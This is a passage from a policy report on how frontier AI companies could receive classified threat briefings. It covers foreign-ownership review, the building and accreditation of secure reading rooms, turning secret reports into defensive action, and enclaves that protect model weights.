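OpenAI has the largest publicly reported foreign shareholding of the three. In February 2026 the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to invest another $30 billion, which would bring its total to $64.6 billion and its stake to about 13%, according to SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). That stake would be more than twice the form's 5% threshold. A board resolution might be enough if SoftBank has no right to a board seat and no important vetoes. If it does have a right to a seat, OpenAI would probably need a security control agreement.

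MGX, an investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, co-led the same funding round, according to OpenAI. The size of its stake has not been widely reported. A small stake might not reach the 5% threshold by itself, but OpenAI would still have to disclose its agreement with MGX and add MGX's shares to any others held from the United Arab Emirates. DCSA might worry more about a small state-backed investor with special information rights than about SoftBank's 13% stake.

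Anthropic's two largest reported corporate shareholders are American, so they don't raise a FOCI question. In its stock-market filing, Anthropic projected that Amazon would own 14.7% and Google 13.7% after the listing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Their shares would generally carry no votes, while a company belonging to the founders would hold 50.1% of the voting power. The foreign investors include GIC (2026), which manages Singapore's foreign reserves, but the size of its stake isn't widely reported. Because the founders' company would hold most of the votes, no foreign shareholder could take control by buying shares on the market.

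Anthropic's contracts may therefore need more attention than its shares. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported that the company's filing showed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. To complete the form, Anthropic would need to identify which of its landlords and lenders are foreign, including American companies under foreign control. The total doesn't show how much it owes to each.

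xAI belongs to SpaceX, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), so DCSA would have to examine the owners of both companies. There are no widely reported percentages for foreign holdings in either. SpaceX has launched secret satellites for the US government for years, so DCSA has probably examined its ownership already. That should make xAI's case easier, though xAI would probably still need its own clearance to receive classified reports.

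Based on public figures, none of the three companies appears to have a foreign owner large enough to need a proxy agreement or a voting trust. Vetoes, side letters or loan conditions could still change that, and the public rarely learns about them.

### What a stock-market listing changes

A listing makes large shareholdings easier to see. In June 2026, before Anthropic's filing was public, Fortune (2026) could only estimate Amazon's stake at a percentage in the mid-to-high teens. The filing gave a projected figure to one decimal place. After a listing, investors who acquire more than 5% of a class of voting shares must generally report their holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the company must attach those reports to its FOCI form.

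A listing can also remove some sources of influence. Investors in private companies often hold preferred shares with vetoes, information rights or board seats, and these rights usually end when the shares convert to ordinary shares at listing. A company that expects to list within a few months might not need to negotiate over them.

A listed company can't choose who buys its shares. Many investors hold them in "street name", so the shareholder register shows a broker instead of the real owner. If brokers and other nominees hold 5% or more of a class of voting shares, the company has to identify any foreign institution with a stake of at least 5%. It also has to report whether any investor has tried to influence its management or strategy, even if the attempt failed. A foreign fund could buy 6% on the market without asking the company, which might then have to update its form.

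Founder control makes foreign share purchases less worrying. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects Anthropic's founders to run the company indefinitely through a special class of share. But this concentrates power in a few people, so DCSA would look more closely at their citizenship and foreign business ties.

### The proposed rule for unclassified contracts

AI companies may soon have to go through a FOCI review even if they never apply for a clearance. In May 2026 the Defense Department proposed a rule that would require these reviews for contracts above $5 million, whether or not they involve classified information (Federal Register, 2026). Officials couldn't award or extend such a contract unless DCSA's online system listed the company as eligible. A company with a fixable problem would have to agree to fix it within 90 days of the award.

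The rule was still a proposal in summer 2026. Comments closed on 6 July, and the law firm Covington (2026) expected a final version later in the year. An AI company should check whether the rule is final before bidding for a large defence contract.

Many AI companies might be exempt, because the proposal leaves out commercial products and services unless a senior official decides that a contract could endanger national security through sensitive data, systems or processes. Access to a general AI model is probably a commercial service, but using it to plan military operations could easily involve sensitive data. The department hadn't yet chosen the official when it published the proposal. CODSIA (2026), a council of contractors' associations, also complained that the proposal didn't define the key terms.

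The rule could slow ordinary clearances too. The department estimated that it might affect 37,740 businesses. This is a rough guess, which started from 3,774 companies with large non-commercial contracts and assumed two bidders for each and five subcontractors for each bidder. CODSIA, whose members would benefit from a lighter rule, doubted that DCSA had the staff or the computer systems to cope. But the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, had found that DCSA's system was slow and often out of service. If DCSA doesn't get more staff, an AI company applying for a reading room could wait behind thousands of ordinary suppliers.

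### Is a separate subsidiary enough?

A company with complicated foreign ownership can't avoid a FOCI review by clearing only a subsidiary, because DCSA also looks at the subsidiary's parents. If the parent is under FOCI, the subsidiary will probably need its own agreement, with separate email and networks.

A cleared subsidiary can still work for a reading room because only a few people need to use the room. The subsidiary could employ the parent's threat analysts and provide security services to the parent, under a plan that DCSA approves for work the two share. The analysts could send the parent unclassified instructions, such as an order to replace a certain type of router, though the parent's engineers might not learn why. If DCSA treated the parent as foreign-controlled, the reading room would probably also need to be in a separate building from the parent.

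An enclave is a harder case because it protects the company's main asset. If the parent keeps the weights, the subsidiary's walls and cleared directors don't protect them. If the parent moves the weights into the subsidiary, it also has to move the researchers who train the models, the computers that run them and the contracts that pay for both. Nearly the whole business would then be inside a subsidiary that the parent owned but couldn't fully supervise.

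If the parent were under foreign control, the government might require a proxy agreement or a voting trust. The subsidiary would then have to be able to survive as an independent business, which would be difficult if it relied on the parent for money or computing. The foreign owner could also keep the right to approve a sale of the subsidiary's assets or their use as collateral. At most companies these decisions are rare and involve buildings and equipment, but at an AI company they could affect who controls the model weights.

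A private enclave that holds nothing classified needs no FOCI review, so the company would have to protect it through its own agreements with investors, lenders and suppliers. It could refuse to give investors technical information about the enclave, keep observers out of board discussions about it, and never use the weights as collateral. It should also decide whether any foreign data centre may hold a copy, since an enclave in Texas does little to protect weights that are also stored on a server abroad.

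### Vetting investors without an AI security standard

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), chaired by the Treasury, also reviews deals that could give a foreigner control of an American business, as well as some smaller investments. If the business needs classified access, CFIUS and DCSA review the deal at the same time but under separate rules and deadlines. DCSA can recommend a full CFIUS investigation if it can't agree with the companies on a FOCI plan.

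CFIUS can examine an investment in an AI company that has no clearance and no classified information, so its review is more relevant to a private enclave than DCSA's. But officials also need to know what counts as good security for model weights, and in 2025 they had no detailed government standard to apply. When Mitch and colleagues sketched a mandatory regime for high-risk developers, they based its security requirements on NIST standards "if developed".

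Without such a standard, CFIUS can ask a foreign fund to give up its board seat, but it has no agreed list of protections to demand for the weights. It would have to write the security terms for each deal separately. It could borrow from RAND's benchmarks for SL4 and SL5, though RAND didn't intend them as a compliance standard.

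## Building and accrediting a reading room

Before a company starts building a reading room, an accrediting official has to accept the design. This official is the government employee who will later approve the room itself. The company therefore needs to know which agency the official will come from, which depends on the kind of secrets the room will hold.

### Choosing between Secret material and SCI

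A company that wants only ordinary Secret reports can use what the Defense Department calls an open storage area. *Modernizing the Secure Area* (Fisher, 2026) describes this as the most common kind of secure room, with reinforced walls, heavy doors, special locks and alarms. Reports that belong to an intelligence compartment (SCI) need a SCIF, which must meet stricter rules on construction and electronic signals.

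The simpler room, an open storage area, is also easier to get approved than a SCIF. Since January 2026, DCSA has let contractors that follow its procedures approve their own open storage areas, according to NISPPAC (2026), a committee where officials and contractors discuss industrial security. DCSA may hesitate to give that authority to a newly cleared company, but the company would still be dealing with an agency it knows. For a SCIF, it would need accreditation from an intelligence community official.

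A room approved only up to Secret may not be cleared to hold many of the reports on state hackers that the company wants to read. Before hiring an architect, the company should ask the agency that will brief it how a few typical reports are classified.

### From decision to first briefing

The main rules for building a SCIF are in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021), which put ICD 705 into practice. Together with a planning guide from SAME (2026), a society of military engineers, they give roughly this order of work:

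1. The company and its government sponsor establish why they need the room, and the sponsor provides an accrediting official.
2. A site security manager works with the official to assess the threats to the site, including who occupies the neighbouring offices.
3. The manager writes a construction security plan, which covers who may work on the site and who may see the drawings.
4. A government specialist checks whether the design needs protection against stray electronic signals.
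5. The accrediting official approves the concept, the security plan and the final design.
6. The builders start work. The manager inspects the site regularly and reports any breach of the plan within three business days.
7. The official reviews the finished room and its paperwork, and accredits it.

The local building department also has to approve the design. Adamo Security's *The 6-Step Process to Integrating the Correct High-Security Features That Guarantee Accreditation* lists this step after the accrediting official's approval and allows four to 24 weeks for the design itself.

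Finding the accrediting official may be the hardest step for an AI company. Adamo Security, which builds SCIFs, says a contractor normally gets one through the agency that gave it a classified contract. A company whose only link to the government is a threat-sharing agreement has no such contract. The CIA would be an awkward sponsor, because NISPPAC's *Public Meeting Report for the 74th Meeting* (2025) says the agency requires everyone to be tied to an active contract. An agency may be willing to send briefers but not to accredit a room, so the company should get both promises in writing.

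The specifications recommend hiring American companies that employ US citizens to build the room, though lawful permanent residents may also do the work. Officials have considered a citizens-only rule, but at the March 2026 NISPPAC meeting the representative of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) couldn't say whether they still intended to introduce one.

### What the specifications require

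Most of a SCIF is ordinary building material. The specifications add requirements for how builders assemble it and who can enter.

| Measure | What the room needs | What it is meant to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Walls | Three layers of plasterboard, continuing above any false ceiling | Entry from a neighbouring office |
| Main door | Approved combination lock and deadbolt, automatic closer, secured hinges | Lock-picking, or removing the door |
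| Windows and ducts | Few windows, none that open; bars or grilles across most large ducts | Climbing or looking in |
| Sound protection | Insulation, sealed joints and treated ducts | Listening from outside |
| Alarms | Sensors on every outside door and on windows near the ground | Entry while the room is empty |
| Access control | An approved entry device on the main door | Uncleared colleagues walking in |
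| Device rules | No phones or other recording devices without approval | Hidden recording or transmission |
| Signal shielding | Foil or another barrier, where the government specialist orders it | Reading a computer's stray signals from outside |

The room is easier to build if staff lock all documents in an approved safe overnight. The standard wall is then enough, and guards have 15 minutes to respond to an alarm. If staff leave documents on desks overnight, the walls need steel mesh or plywood inside and guards have only five minutes. The official can relax both of these stricter requirements if the building has its own guards or controlled entrances, as many AI companies' offices do. Even so, a team with only a few dozen reports is probably better off using the safe.

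The company should also decide early whether it wants video calls, because soundproofing is much easier to improve before the walls are finished. Adamo Security gives a minimum sound transmission class (a rating of how well a wall blocks sound) of 45 for a room without loudspeakers and 50 for one with them.

Shielding weakens the electromagnetic signals that equipment gives off, which can reveal the information it processes. SAME's *Creating SCIFs That Secure and Inspire* recounts that engineers at Bell Labs found during the Second World War that signals from their encryption machines revealed patterns in the messages. Modern computers also emit signals, and the measures against this kind of leak are known as TEMPEST. The published specifications require shielding only when the TEMPEST specialist orders it for a room that processes information electronically and whose surroundings don't weaken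 the signals enough, so a room that holds only paper might not need any. Fisher goes further and describes a finished SCIF as essentially a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves.

### What changed in 2025

Accounts of the 2025 changes to ICD 705 disagree about whether a new standard came into force. Three Holland & Knight lawyers, Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, wrote in *Leasing SCIF Space* (2025) that ODNI had already made the largest update since 2010. They reported that radio-frequency shielding now had to be built into the walls, ceilings and doors, and that many existing SCIFs would need a complete rebuild. They also listed new TEMPEST measures, including shielded cables and power-line filters. DAVIS Construction's *ICD 705 RF Shielding Requirements* (2025) put the minimum shielding at 40 decibels, which would cut the power of an escaping signal to one ten-thousandth,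 and described outside testing as mandatory.

The public record doesn't support the claim that a new standard was in force. In May 2025 ODNI told contractors that it planned to revise all 14 chapters of the specifications. In March 2026 contractors were still waiting for a revision of the standard that the specifications implement, according to minutes published by NISPPAC (2026). Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026) reported that the 2021 specifications still applied after that, though a new version was on its way. The 2021 specifications don't require every wall of an ordinary SCIF in the United States to meet a 40-decibel minimum. The CIA had also told contractors that they didn't need to pay for TEMPEST testing if they built to its standards.

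Owners of older rooms came under new pressure in 2025. In January the Director of National Intelligence ordered all SCIFs to meet ICD 705 by the end of 2028, according to Fisher. Contractors had until the end of 2025 to write compliance plans. On 4 May 2026, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center withdrew the requirement for those plans. Cushman & Wakefield, a property firm that advises contractors, took this to mean that individual agencies and programmes would now decide how quickly rooms must comply. Fisher still gave the 2028 deadline in July.

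An AI company building its first SCIF has no old room to upgrade, so the deadline hardly affects it. The coming revision could affect it, because Cushman & Wakefield reports that already accredited rooms won't be exempt from future requirements. Agencies also interpret the current rules differently. At a meeting reported by NISPPAC (2024), a contractors' representative complained that the government had no government-wide policy for applying ICD 705 and TEMPEST. The representative also doubted that the government could find enough specialists. Contractors have since warned that a new tool for assessing TEMPEST risk seems likely to rate everything as high risk.

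The company should therefore ask its TEMPEST specialist whether to install shielding while the walls are open, even if the current rules don't require it. Adding it later could mean closing the room and tearing out the walls.

### How long it takes

Published estimates of how long a SCIF takes range from six months to three years, partly because they count different stages. Adamo Security says even the smallest project rarely takes less than six months from bidding to moving in. Cushman & Wakefield gives 12 to 24 months or longer for planning, construction and accreditation together. Stolley and colleagues give 12 to 18 months for accreditation alone.

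*Navigating the new era of SCIF construction* (2025), in the trade magazine Area Development, gives the longest estimate, 24 to 36 months. It puts accreditation at 12 to 18 months, warns that this could double under the new rules, and then presents the doubled figure as "the new estimated timeframe". The forecast hadn't come true by March 2026, when contractors told NISPPAC that accreditation was still taking 12 to 18 months.

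It isn't clear when those 12 to 18 months begin. NAVFAC (2022), the US Navy's construction command, says accreditation starts during planning, and SAME (2024) describes it as a series of approvals, so the estimate may include construction time. If the 12 to 18 months start after construction, the whole project could easily take more than two years. Adamo Security says the most common obstacle is getting time with government officials, who have large caseloads and usually want to visit the site.

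A company can reasonably assume that a small SCIF will take 18 months from the first meeting with the accrediting official, though it could well take longer. The facility clearance takes additional time, but the company can do some of the planning while it waits for the clearance.

### Building, renting or borrowing a room

A company that builds its own room has the most control over when its staff can read, but it has to do all the work described above. If it rents its office, it also needs the landlord's permission to alter the walls. Stolley and colleagues recommend that tenants settle in the lease who maintains the SCIF, get advance approval for any upgrades the government later demands, and keep a right to leave if the building can't support those upgrades.

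Renting a finished SCIF can be much faster than building one. According to Area Development, however, providers are few and tend to charge a lot, and some agencies forbid contractors to use them. Congress has also created a pilot programme that lets small defence contractors and universities do classified work on a provider's systems, but a frontier AI company may be too large to qualify.

The specifications also include a procedure for sharing another contractor's SCIF. This could suit a team that needs a room for two hours a week, if the host and the responsible agencies agree. The AI company would have to work around the host's schedule, and the host, which might be a competitor, would learn when the company was having urgent meetings.

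A modular SCIF arrives partly or fully assembled, which can reduce building work in the office, but an accrediting official must still approve it. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center warns that manufacturers may be wrong when they claim a unit needs no modification. A buyer should show the official the exact model and its intended location before paying.

For a first briefing, the company could ask for a temporary secure working area. This is an accredited room where people may read and discuss SCI for less than 40 hours a month, for up to a year. The only special construction it needs is soundproofing for conversations, though the official may also require an alarm or a search for listening devices. A weekly two-hour briefing would use about nine hours a month.

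A temporary area can't store SCI, so the briefer has to take the documents away. The company also can't use it as a normal meeting room between briefings, because only people with at least a Secret clearance may enter. To keep using the area beyond the approved period, the company needs a plan for a permanent room. A permanent room without storage, called a secure working area, needs the same standard wall and 15-minute alarm response as a SCIF with a safe. A company that expects to keep using its room therefore gains little by giving up the safe, unless its sponsor doesn't want documents left there.

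A company that expects only a few briefings a year may be best off travelling to a government site instead of building its own reading room. This works badly in an emergency if the site is several hours away.

### Running the room with five people

Suppose Fernley, the imaginary AI developer from the ownership example, has a SCIF for its head of security, its facility security officer, two threat analysts and an engineer. The room has a table, a safe and a secure phone. One of the five has to be responsible for the room every day, though it doesn't need a full-time receptionist.

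Whoever arrives first opens the combination lock and turns off the alarm, and the company records who did so. Everyone leaves their phone in a locker outside. The last person to leave puts the documents in the safe, checks the doors and turns the alarm back on. Someone must be able to respond to the alarm within 15 minutes, even at night, so Fernley would probably need an arrangement with its building guards.

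A visiting official also needs the right approvals. If Fernley keeps documents from a compartment the visitor can't access, staff should put those documents away before the visitor enters. An uncleared electrician causes more disruption, because staff have to hide everything classified and stay with the electrician throughout the job.

The team would use the secure phone for questions that can't wait for the next visit. Everyone in the room during a call must be allowed to hear it, and the speakerphone stays off unless Fernley built the walls for amplified sound. Reports should go back to the agency or be destroyed when the team no longer needs them, since each one left in the safe has to be checked and protected.

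Five people are a sensible minimum if Fernley wants at least two available during holidays and illness. The sponsor has to approve and brief each of them for SCI, and contractors have complained for more than a year about how slowly the military departments process these approvals. An Air Force pilot program cut the processing time by 60% to 80%, so much of the delay is avoidable, but Fernley can't fix it itself.

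### When the room doesn't work

A company can finish a room that meets the specifications and still find nobody willing to accredit it. A company that can't name its accrediting official by the time the builder is ordering materials should stop work until it can. If the walls are already closed, the official may accept other protections for anything that departs from the standard, or may ask for part of the room to be rebuilt. A company that buys someone else's old SCIF should ask for the construction records before signing, since an official may have little other evidence of what is inside the walls.

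A company might have an accredited room but no classified network, because accreditation covers only the space and a computer system needs its own authorization. DCSA took an average of 64 days to authorize the systems it oversaw, according to the March 2026 NISPPAC minutes. For a connection to SIPRNet, the Defense Department's Secret-level network, several other defense offices must finish their work before DCSA can begin. If officials still deliver every report by hand months after the room opened, the company can ask which of those approvals is missing. A monthly paper briefing may be all it needs, but it will hear about an urgent threat only as fast as somebody can phone or travel.

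The last kind of failure is that the briefings stop, which is easy to overlook because the room itself is fine. Fernley's five staff have their clearances and the alarm works, but the visitor log shows no briefing for three months. Perhaps the official who championed the arrangement has changed jobs, or the agency never set aside anyone's time for it. If the sponsor withdraws the accreditation, Fernley can usually recover it fairly easily within a year, provided it keeps the room secured at the Secret level. Adamo Security's *The ICD 705 de-accreditation process and how the facility can be re-accredited* puts the average wait at two months. But Fernley would also need an agency with a reason to return, so before it builds anything it should ask its sponsor for a named briefer and dates for the first few visits.

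## Using classified briefings to improve a company's defences

A reading room makes model weights safer only if the company changes its defences because of what someone reads there. Most of the people who run the servers don't have the clearances needed to read the reports, so the company has to turn a secret report into instructions they can follow without seeing the report.

### One warning, from briefing to repair

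Suppose a US agency learns that a foreign intelligence service has broken into a firm that makes remote-maintenance software for servers. The spies plan to hide code in the next update and use it to enter AI companies' data centres. The agency heard this from an agent inside the foreign service, so the report is Top Secret and belongs to a compartment that few people may access. An official brings it to the reading room at Fernley, the imaginary AI developer, and shows it to the head of security and the team's engineer.

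They first have to find out whether Fernley uses the software. The official may not know, since Fernley has probably never given the agency a list of its systems. If the supplier's name is classified, they can't simply search Fernley's inventory for it, because typing it into an ordinary computer would put classified information on an unclassified system. Instead, they can print a list of everything at Fernley that accepts remote connections and take it into the room. They find the software on 400 servers, some of which hold weights. If a contractor had installed it without updating the inventory, they might have wrongly decided that Fernley was safe.

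Next, they ask for a tearline to show their colleagues. The full report might identify the foreign service, the supplier, the date of the update and the agency's reasons for trusting its source. A useful tearline would keep the supplier's name, advice to block its updates and a few technical signs of a break-in. The agency may refuse to name the supplier, because so few people in the foreign service know about the plan that naming the supplier could expose the source. Fernley would then get only a general warning about remote-maintenance software, which is a weak reason to remove any particular product.

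Tearlines can also be slow. *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020), by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, describes the process at CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency. Analysts received classified indicators (technical traces of an attack, such as a malicious internet address) by email and typed them into a Top Secret system. They then removed the classified parts and emailed the rest to an unclassified system, because the two systems had no automatic link. CISA may have improved this since, but someone still has to decide what is safe to release.

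With a usable tearline, Fernley's head of security orders the infrastructure team to block the supplier's updates, cut the software off from the network and change every password it has used. The engineers may hear only that the order is urgent. They could reasonably object, since they will have to maintain 400 servers by hand and may have to stop a training run for a day. If they don't know the reason for the order, they also can't tell which shortcuts are safe. They might think it harmless to leave the software on a few awkward machines, but the spies need only one. The order should therefore state the exact result the head of security wants and rule out exceptions.

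If the manager of the training run refuses, the chief executive can settle the argument. The chief executive normally has a clearance but may need separate approval for this compartment before learning why the order matters. Fernley can avoid waiting for that approval by agreeing in advance how much downtime the head of security may order without giving a reason.

The repair could also endanger the agency's source. If several AI companies drop the same product in one week, the spies may guess that someone has betrayed them. The agency might ask Fernley to hide the change among routine maintenance, which would take little extra effort, or to wait, which could give the spies time to steal its weights.

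Finally, the engineers look for signs that the spies are already inside, and Fernley tells the agency what they found. Mitch and colleagues give an example of two-way sharing in which companies report even when they find nothing. A lead agency then removes the companies' names, passes the findings to the intelligence agencies and gives more detail to the companies that found something.

Fernley might hesitate to admit a possible break-in to a government that also has power over its products. Hersman (2026) argued in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that trust between the government and AI companies was low after June, when the government forced Anthropic to take down two models. Fernley's lawyers would also want to check the law, because the 2015 act that encourages companies to share threat information was due to expire in September 2025, and Mitch and colleagues wanted Congress to clarify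 that its legal protections covered AI developers.

### Which intelligence needs a room

Mitch and colleagues divide threat intelligence into strategic, operational and tactical kinds, based on its time horizon and who uses it. How people use each kind affects whether they need a reading room for it.

| Kind | Example | Who acts on it | Need for a reading room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | A state has made stealing AI weights a priority | Executives who set budgets | Strong, because the evidence is often secret and executives can act without repeating it |
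| Operational | A hacking group is entering AI companies through their suppliers | Security managers and analysts | Moderate, because agencies publish some of it, though often later and with less detail |
| Tactical | A list of internet addresses that the group uses | Security teams and their software | Weak, because nobody can use it until it is on ordinary computers |

An industry expert told Mitch and colleagues that the government shares too much tactical data, which companies can often get themselves, and too few assessments that would help executives make decisions. If that is right, a company that builds a reading room and receives mostly lists of addresses has wasted its money. Companies should ask their sponsors for strategic assessments before building a room.

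Agencies already publish a lot of operational intelligence. In October 2024 the NSA, the FBI and CISA described how Iranian hackers were forcing their way into American infrastructure networks and advised on how to stop them. *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the same agencies warned about Chinese distillation of American models, which means training new models on the American models' answers. The agencies called the tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted", and any AI company could read the warning without a clearance.

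The two-way sharing that Mitch and colleagues describe doesn't need a reading room either. In their example, hackers run a phishing campaign against AI company staff. The intelligence agencies write a tearline, and the lead agency sends it directly to the companies' security teams.

Fernley's warning is different because the tearline might be too vague to justify stopping a training run. Two people who have read the full report can judge whether the threat is worth a day's downtime, and they can ask the official how sure the agency is. They might also hear about the threat days or weeks before the agency can release anything. For operational intelligence, this earlier and fuller warning is the main benefit of paying for a room.

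The government can also use classified intelligence to help a company without showing the intelligence to anyone there. Some government red teams, which attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, use classified reports to imitate Chinese or Russian hackers. A red team could show Fernley that hackers could get in through its maintenance software without revealing that a foreign service planned to do so. Mitch and colleagues cite a CISA team that spent eight months testing one federal agency, whereas commercial tests typically take two to three months.

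A team of government hackers might suit a company that can't get a facility clearance, but such teams are in short supply. Mitch and colleagues report chronic staffing problems and cuts at CISA in early 2025. Some companies may also not want government hackers in their networks.

### How useful government warnings have been

Studies of government threat sharing give some reason to doubt its value, though they mostly cover unclassified information and say little about classified briefings.

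Mitch and colleagues reported that government information was sometimes not actionable or relevant, and that dealing with so many agencies caused confusion. They cite an interview with an industry expert on 12 March 2025 and a 2015 Congressional Research Service report. The complaint about too much tactical data comes from an interview on the same day, quite possibly with the same person. The complaints may be accurate, but this evidence doesn't show how common they are among AI companies.

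They also cite a 2019 survey by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, of IT staff in North America and the United Kingdom whose organisations used threat intelligence. Only 15% to 18% named a government sharing programme as their primary source, and 17% named an industry sharing organisation. The question covered only primary sources, so the government figure leaves out any company that bought most of its intelligence commercially but avoided a serious attack because of a government warning. The survey also took place before most of today's AI companies had much worth stealing.

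The most detailed evidence comes from the DHS inspector general's repeated reviews of Automated Indicator Sharing, a free CISA service that sends unclassified indicators directly between computers. The 2020 review, which covered 2017 and 2018, found that CISA had signed up more participants and shared more indicators but had made limited progress in improving their quality. The service had 252 participating organisations by December 2018, but by June 2019 only four federal bodies and six others were contributing indicators, according to Nextgov's *Government Makes Strides Sharing Cyber Threat Information* (2020).

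DHS OIG (2022) reported that most indicators still lacked the context that decision makers needed to act. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) found that the number of participants outside the federal government had fallen from 252 in 2020 to 87 in 2024. The number of indicators rose tenfold in 2024, to more than 10 million, but a single company supplied 89% of those in the public collection.

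These reviews tested an automatic feed, and a briefing with an official who answers questions could work much better. A reading room might even supply some of the missing context, because cleared employees could read the background to an indicator, which the 2020 review noted could stay classified after CISA had released the indicator itself. But the inspector general blamed the lack of context on limited software, too few staff and outside factors, which a reading room wouldn't fix.

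DHS already clears many people in private companies. CISA maintained 1,991 active clearances for them in 2024, including 396 that it had granted that year. The inspector general confirmed that the count was accurate, but the count doesn't measure whether the holders' companies became harder to attack.

It is hard for outsiders to tell how often a classified warning has stopped an intrusion, because the agency has a reason to keep the warning secret and the company may never learn whether anyone would have attacked the system it repaired. The inspector general's 2025 review offers weaker evidence. The private participants whom the inspector general interviewed called the automated service useful and effective for protecting their systems. However, only 10 of the 135 participants approached gave feedback, and satisfied users may have been more willing to reply.

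A company can collect better evidence itself. After each briefing, Fernley's team could record in the room whether the report was new to them, what they changed and how long that took. If a year of briefings has led to no changes, Fernley should ask for different reports or consider closing the room.

### What the agencies were sharing in December 2026

On 8 December 2026 the NSA said publicly that it was working with AI companies against foreign intelligence services. It warned that those services "are actively targeting" the companies' "models, research, and people" (Lotz 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The NSA said the collaboration would help companies develop their technology securely and "at full speed".

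The statement confirms that the NSA cooperates with the companies, but not that it gives them classified briefings. The agency was also defending itself against reports that it was slowing technology down. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, noted that the NSA didn't say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research.

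The same day, the Washington Post reported that the CIA was giving leading American AI companies some top-secret intelligence and analysis. The briefings covered China's work on AI and were meant to help American companies keep their lead, according to the extracts in Political Wire's *CIA Sharing Secret Intelligence with Top AI Companies* (2026). ПРАЙМ's *СМИ* (2026), a Russian news agency's summary of the story, adds that the CIA had set up a special unit for this. Unnamed sources listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among the recipients.

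If that list is right, Anthropic was receiving secret intelligence even though the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk earlier in the year. That would suggest a company can lose government sales and still keep its briefings. The companies may not have their own reading rooms, since their staff could use the CIA's.

The Pentagon has a separate arrangement. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes contracts from July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. They allow the Pentagon to brief the companies on military missions and threats so that the companies can build more useful products. Google also agreed to brief the Pentagon, in both classified and unclassified settings, on how America's adversaries use AI.

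An AI company may therefore hear about foreign threats from at least three parts of the government, each with its own purpose. Mitch and colleagues had recommended a single lead agency to deal with AI companies, and suggested that CISA or the NSA might suit intelligence work best. Without a lead agency, Fernley's two analysts could spend much of their time working out which agency to contact.

More sharing also doesn't help if the agencies know too little. In July 2026 former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies hadn't kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). Mitch and colleagues suggested ranking threats to AI companies appropriately in the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, which guides what all US intelligence agencies collect. This might make a reading room more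 useful than better walls or faster clearances would, because officials can only brief a company on what their agencies know.

### Briefings that help a company compete

The CIA briefings that the Post described have a different purpose from a warning about hackers, which Fernley could use to protect its servers. A report on how a Chinese developer trains its models might help Fernley build a better product, but it wouldn't directly help stop anyone from stealing Fernley's weights.

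The main objection is that the briefings, as the Post wrote, "appear to break with a long-standing policy" against giving private US companies foreign trade secrets for a competitive advantage. There are good reasons for such a policy. The United States would find it harder to condemn China for stealing on behalf of Chinese companies if the CIA did something similar. The agency would also be favouring the five companies on the reported list over smaller American rivals.

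The reply is that AI has become so important to national security that keeping America's lead in it is itself a security goal. On this view, the CIA should be helping to keep that lead anyway, and a company's commercial advantage is a side effect.

This reply is much more convincing for estimates of how many chips China has, or how soon its models will match American ones, than for a Chinese company's unpublished training method. Such estimates could help a company decide how urgently to improve its security, and they need not contain anyone's trade secrets. An unpublished training method is exactly the sort of secret the policy covers. The CIA could argue, consistently with the Post's wording, that it shares only material like the estimates.

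Some briefings would be useful to a company's researchers as well as its security team. Suppose the CIA discovers that a Chinese developer is using a method that Fernley invented and never published. Fernley's security team needs to know, because somebody may have stolen it. Fernley's researchers would be just as interested in how well the method works on Chinese chips.

Competitive intelligence is also harder for a company to use. A warning can become a tearline such as "remove this software", but a tearline about a training method would probably have to describe the method. A cleared researcher who read the full report couldn't explain it to uncleared colleagues, and might give it away by suggesting the right experiment. Fernley would be safer keeping its researchers out of the reading room and asking for defensive briefings under a separate agreement. The warnings about hackers could then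 continue even if Congress or a later president stopped the CIA's programme.

### Hiring former intelligence officers

AI companies are also hiring former agency staff. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and Anthropic has hired from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), a summary of a Financial Times investigation. Aristedes Mahairas, OpenAI's head of corporate security since August 2025, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, sits on OpenAI's board. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, who was twice deputy director of the CIA.

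Some of these people could make a reading room more useful. A former officer knows how to read an intelligence report, including what an agency means by "moderate confidence", and may know whom to phone when a briefing is late. But former officers don't bring the agency's secrets with them, and the usual clearance rules apply to them.

The companies also have commercial reasons for the hiring. Intelligence Online's *Ruée du secteur de l'IA vers les anciens du renseignement* (2026) links it to their hopes of winning contracts from the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies while their stock-market valuations look shaky. Someone hired to sell models to the CIA may have little time to help secure Fernley's servers. For the reading room, Fernley would do better to look for someone who has written tearlines and so knows which details an agency is likely to release and how to ask for them.

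## Designing an enclave that holds weights and training clusters

The most detailed public design for an enclave is the SL5 Task Force's draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). It describes an isolated network on which a company could train, study and use its most valuable models. The draft is version 0.1 and concentrates on what a company has to start years ahead, such as buildings, chips and a vetted workforce. For most other measures it will build on Impact Level 6, which the *SL5 Control Catalog* describes as the Defense Department's standard for cloud providers that handle Secret information. A company that met every requirement in the draft would therefore still have a lot to do to finish its enclave.

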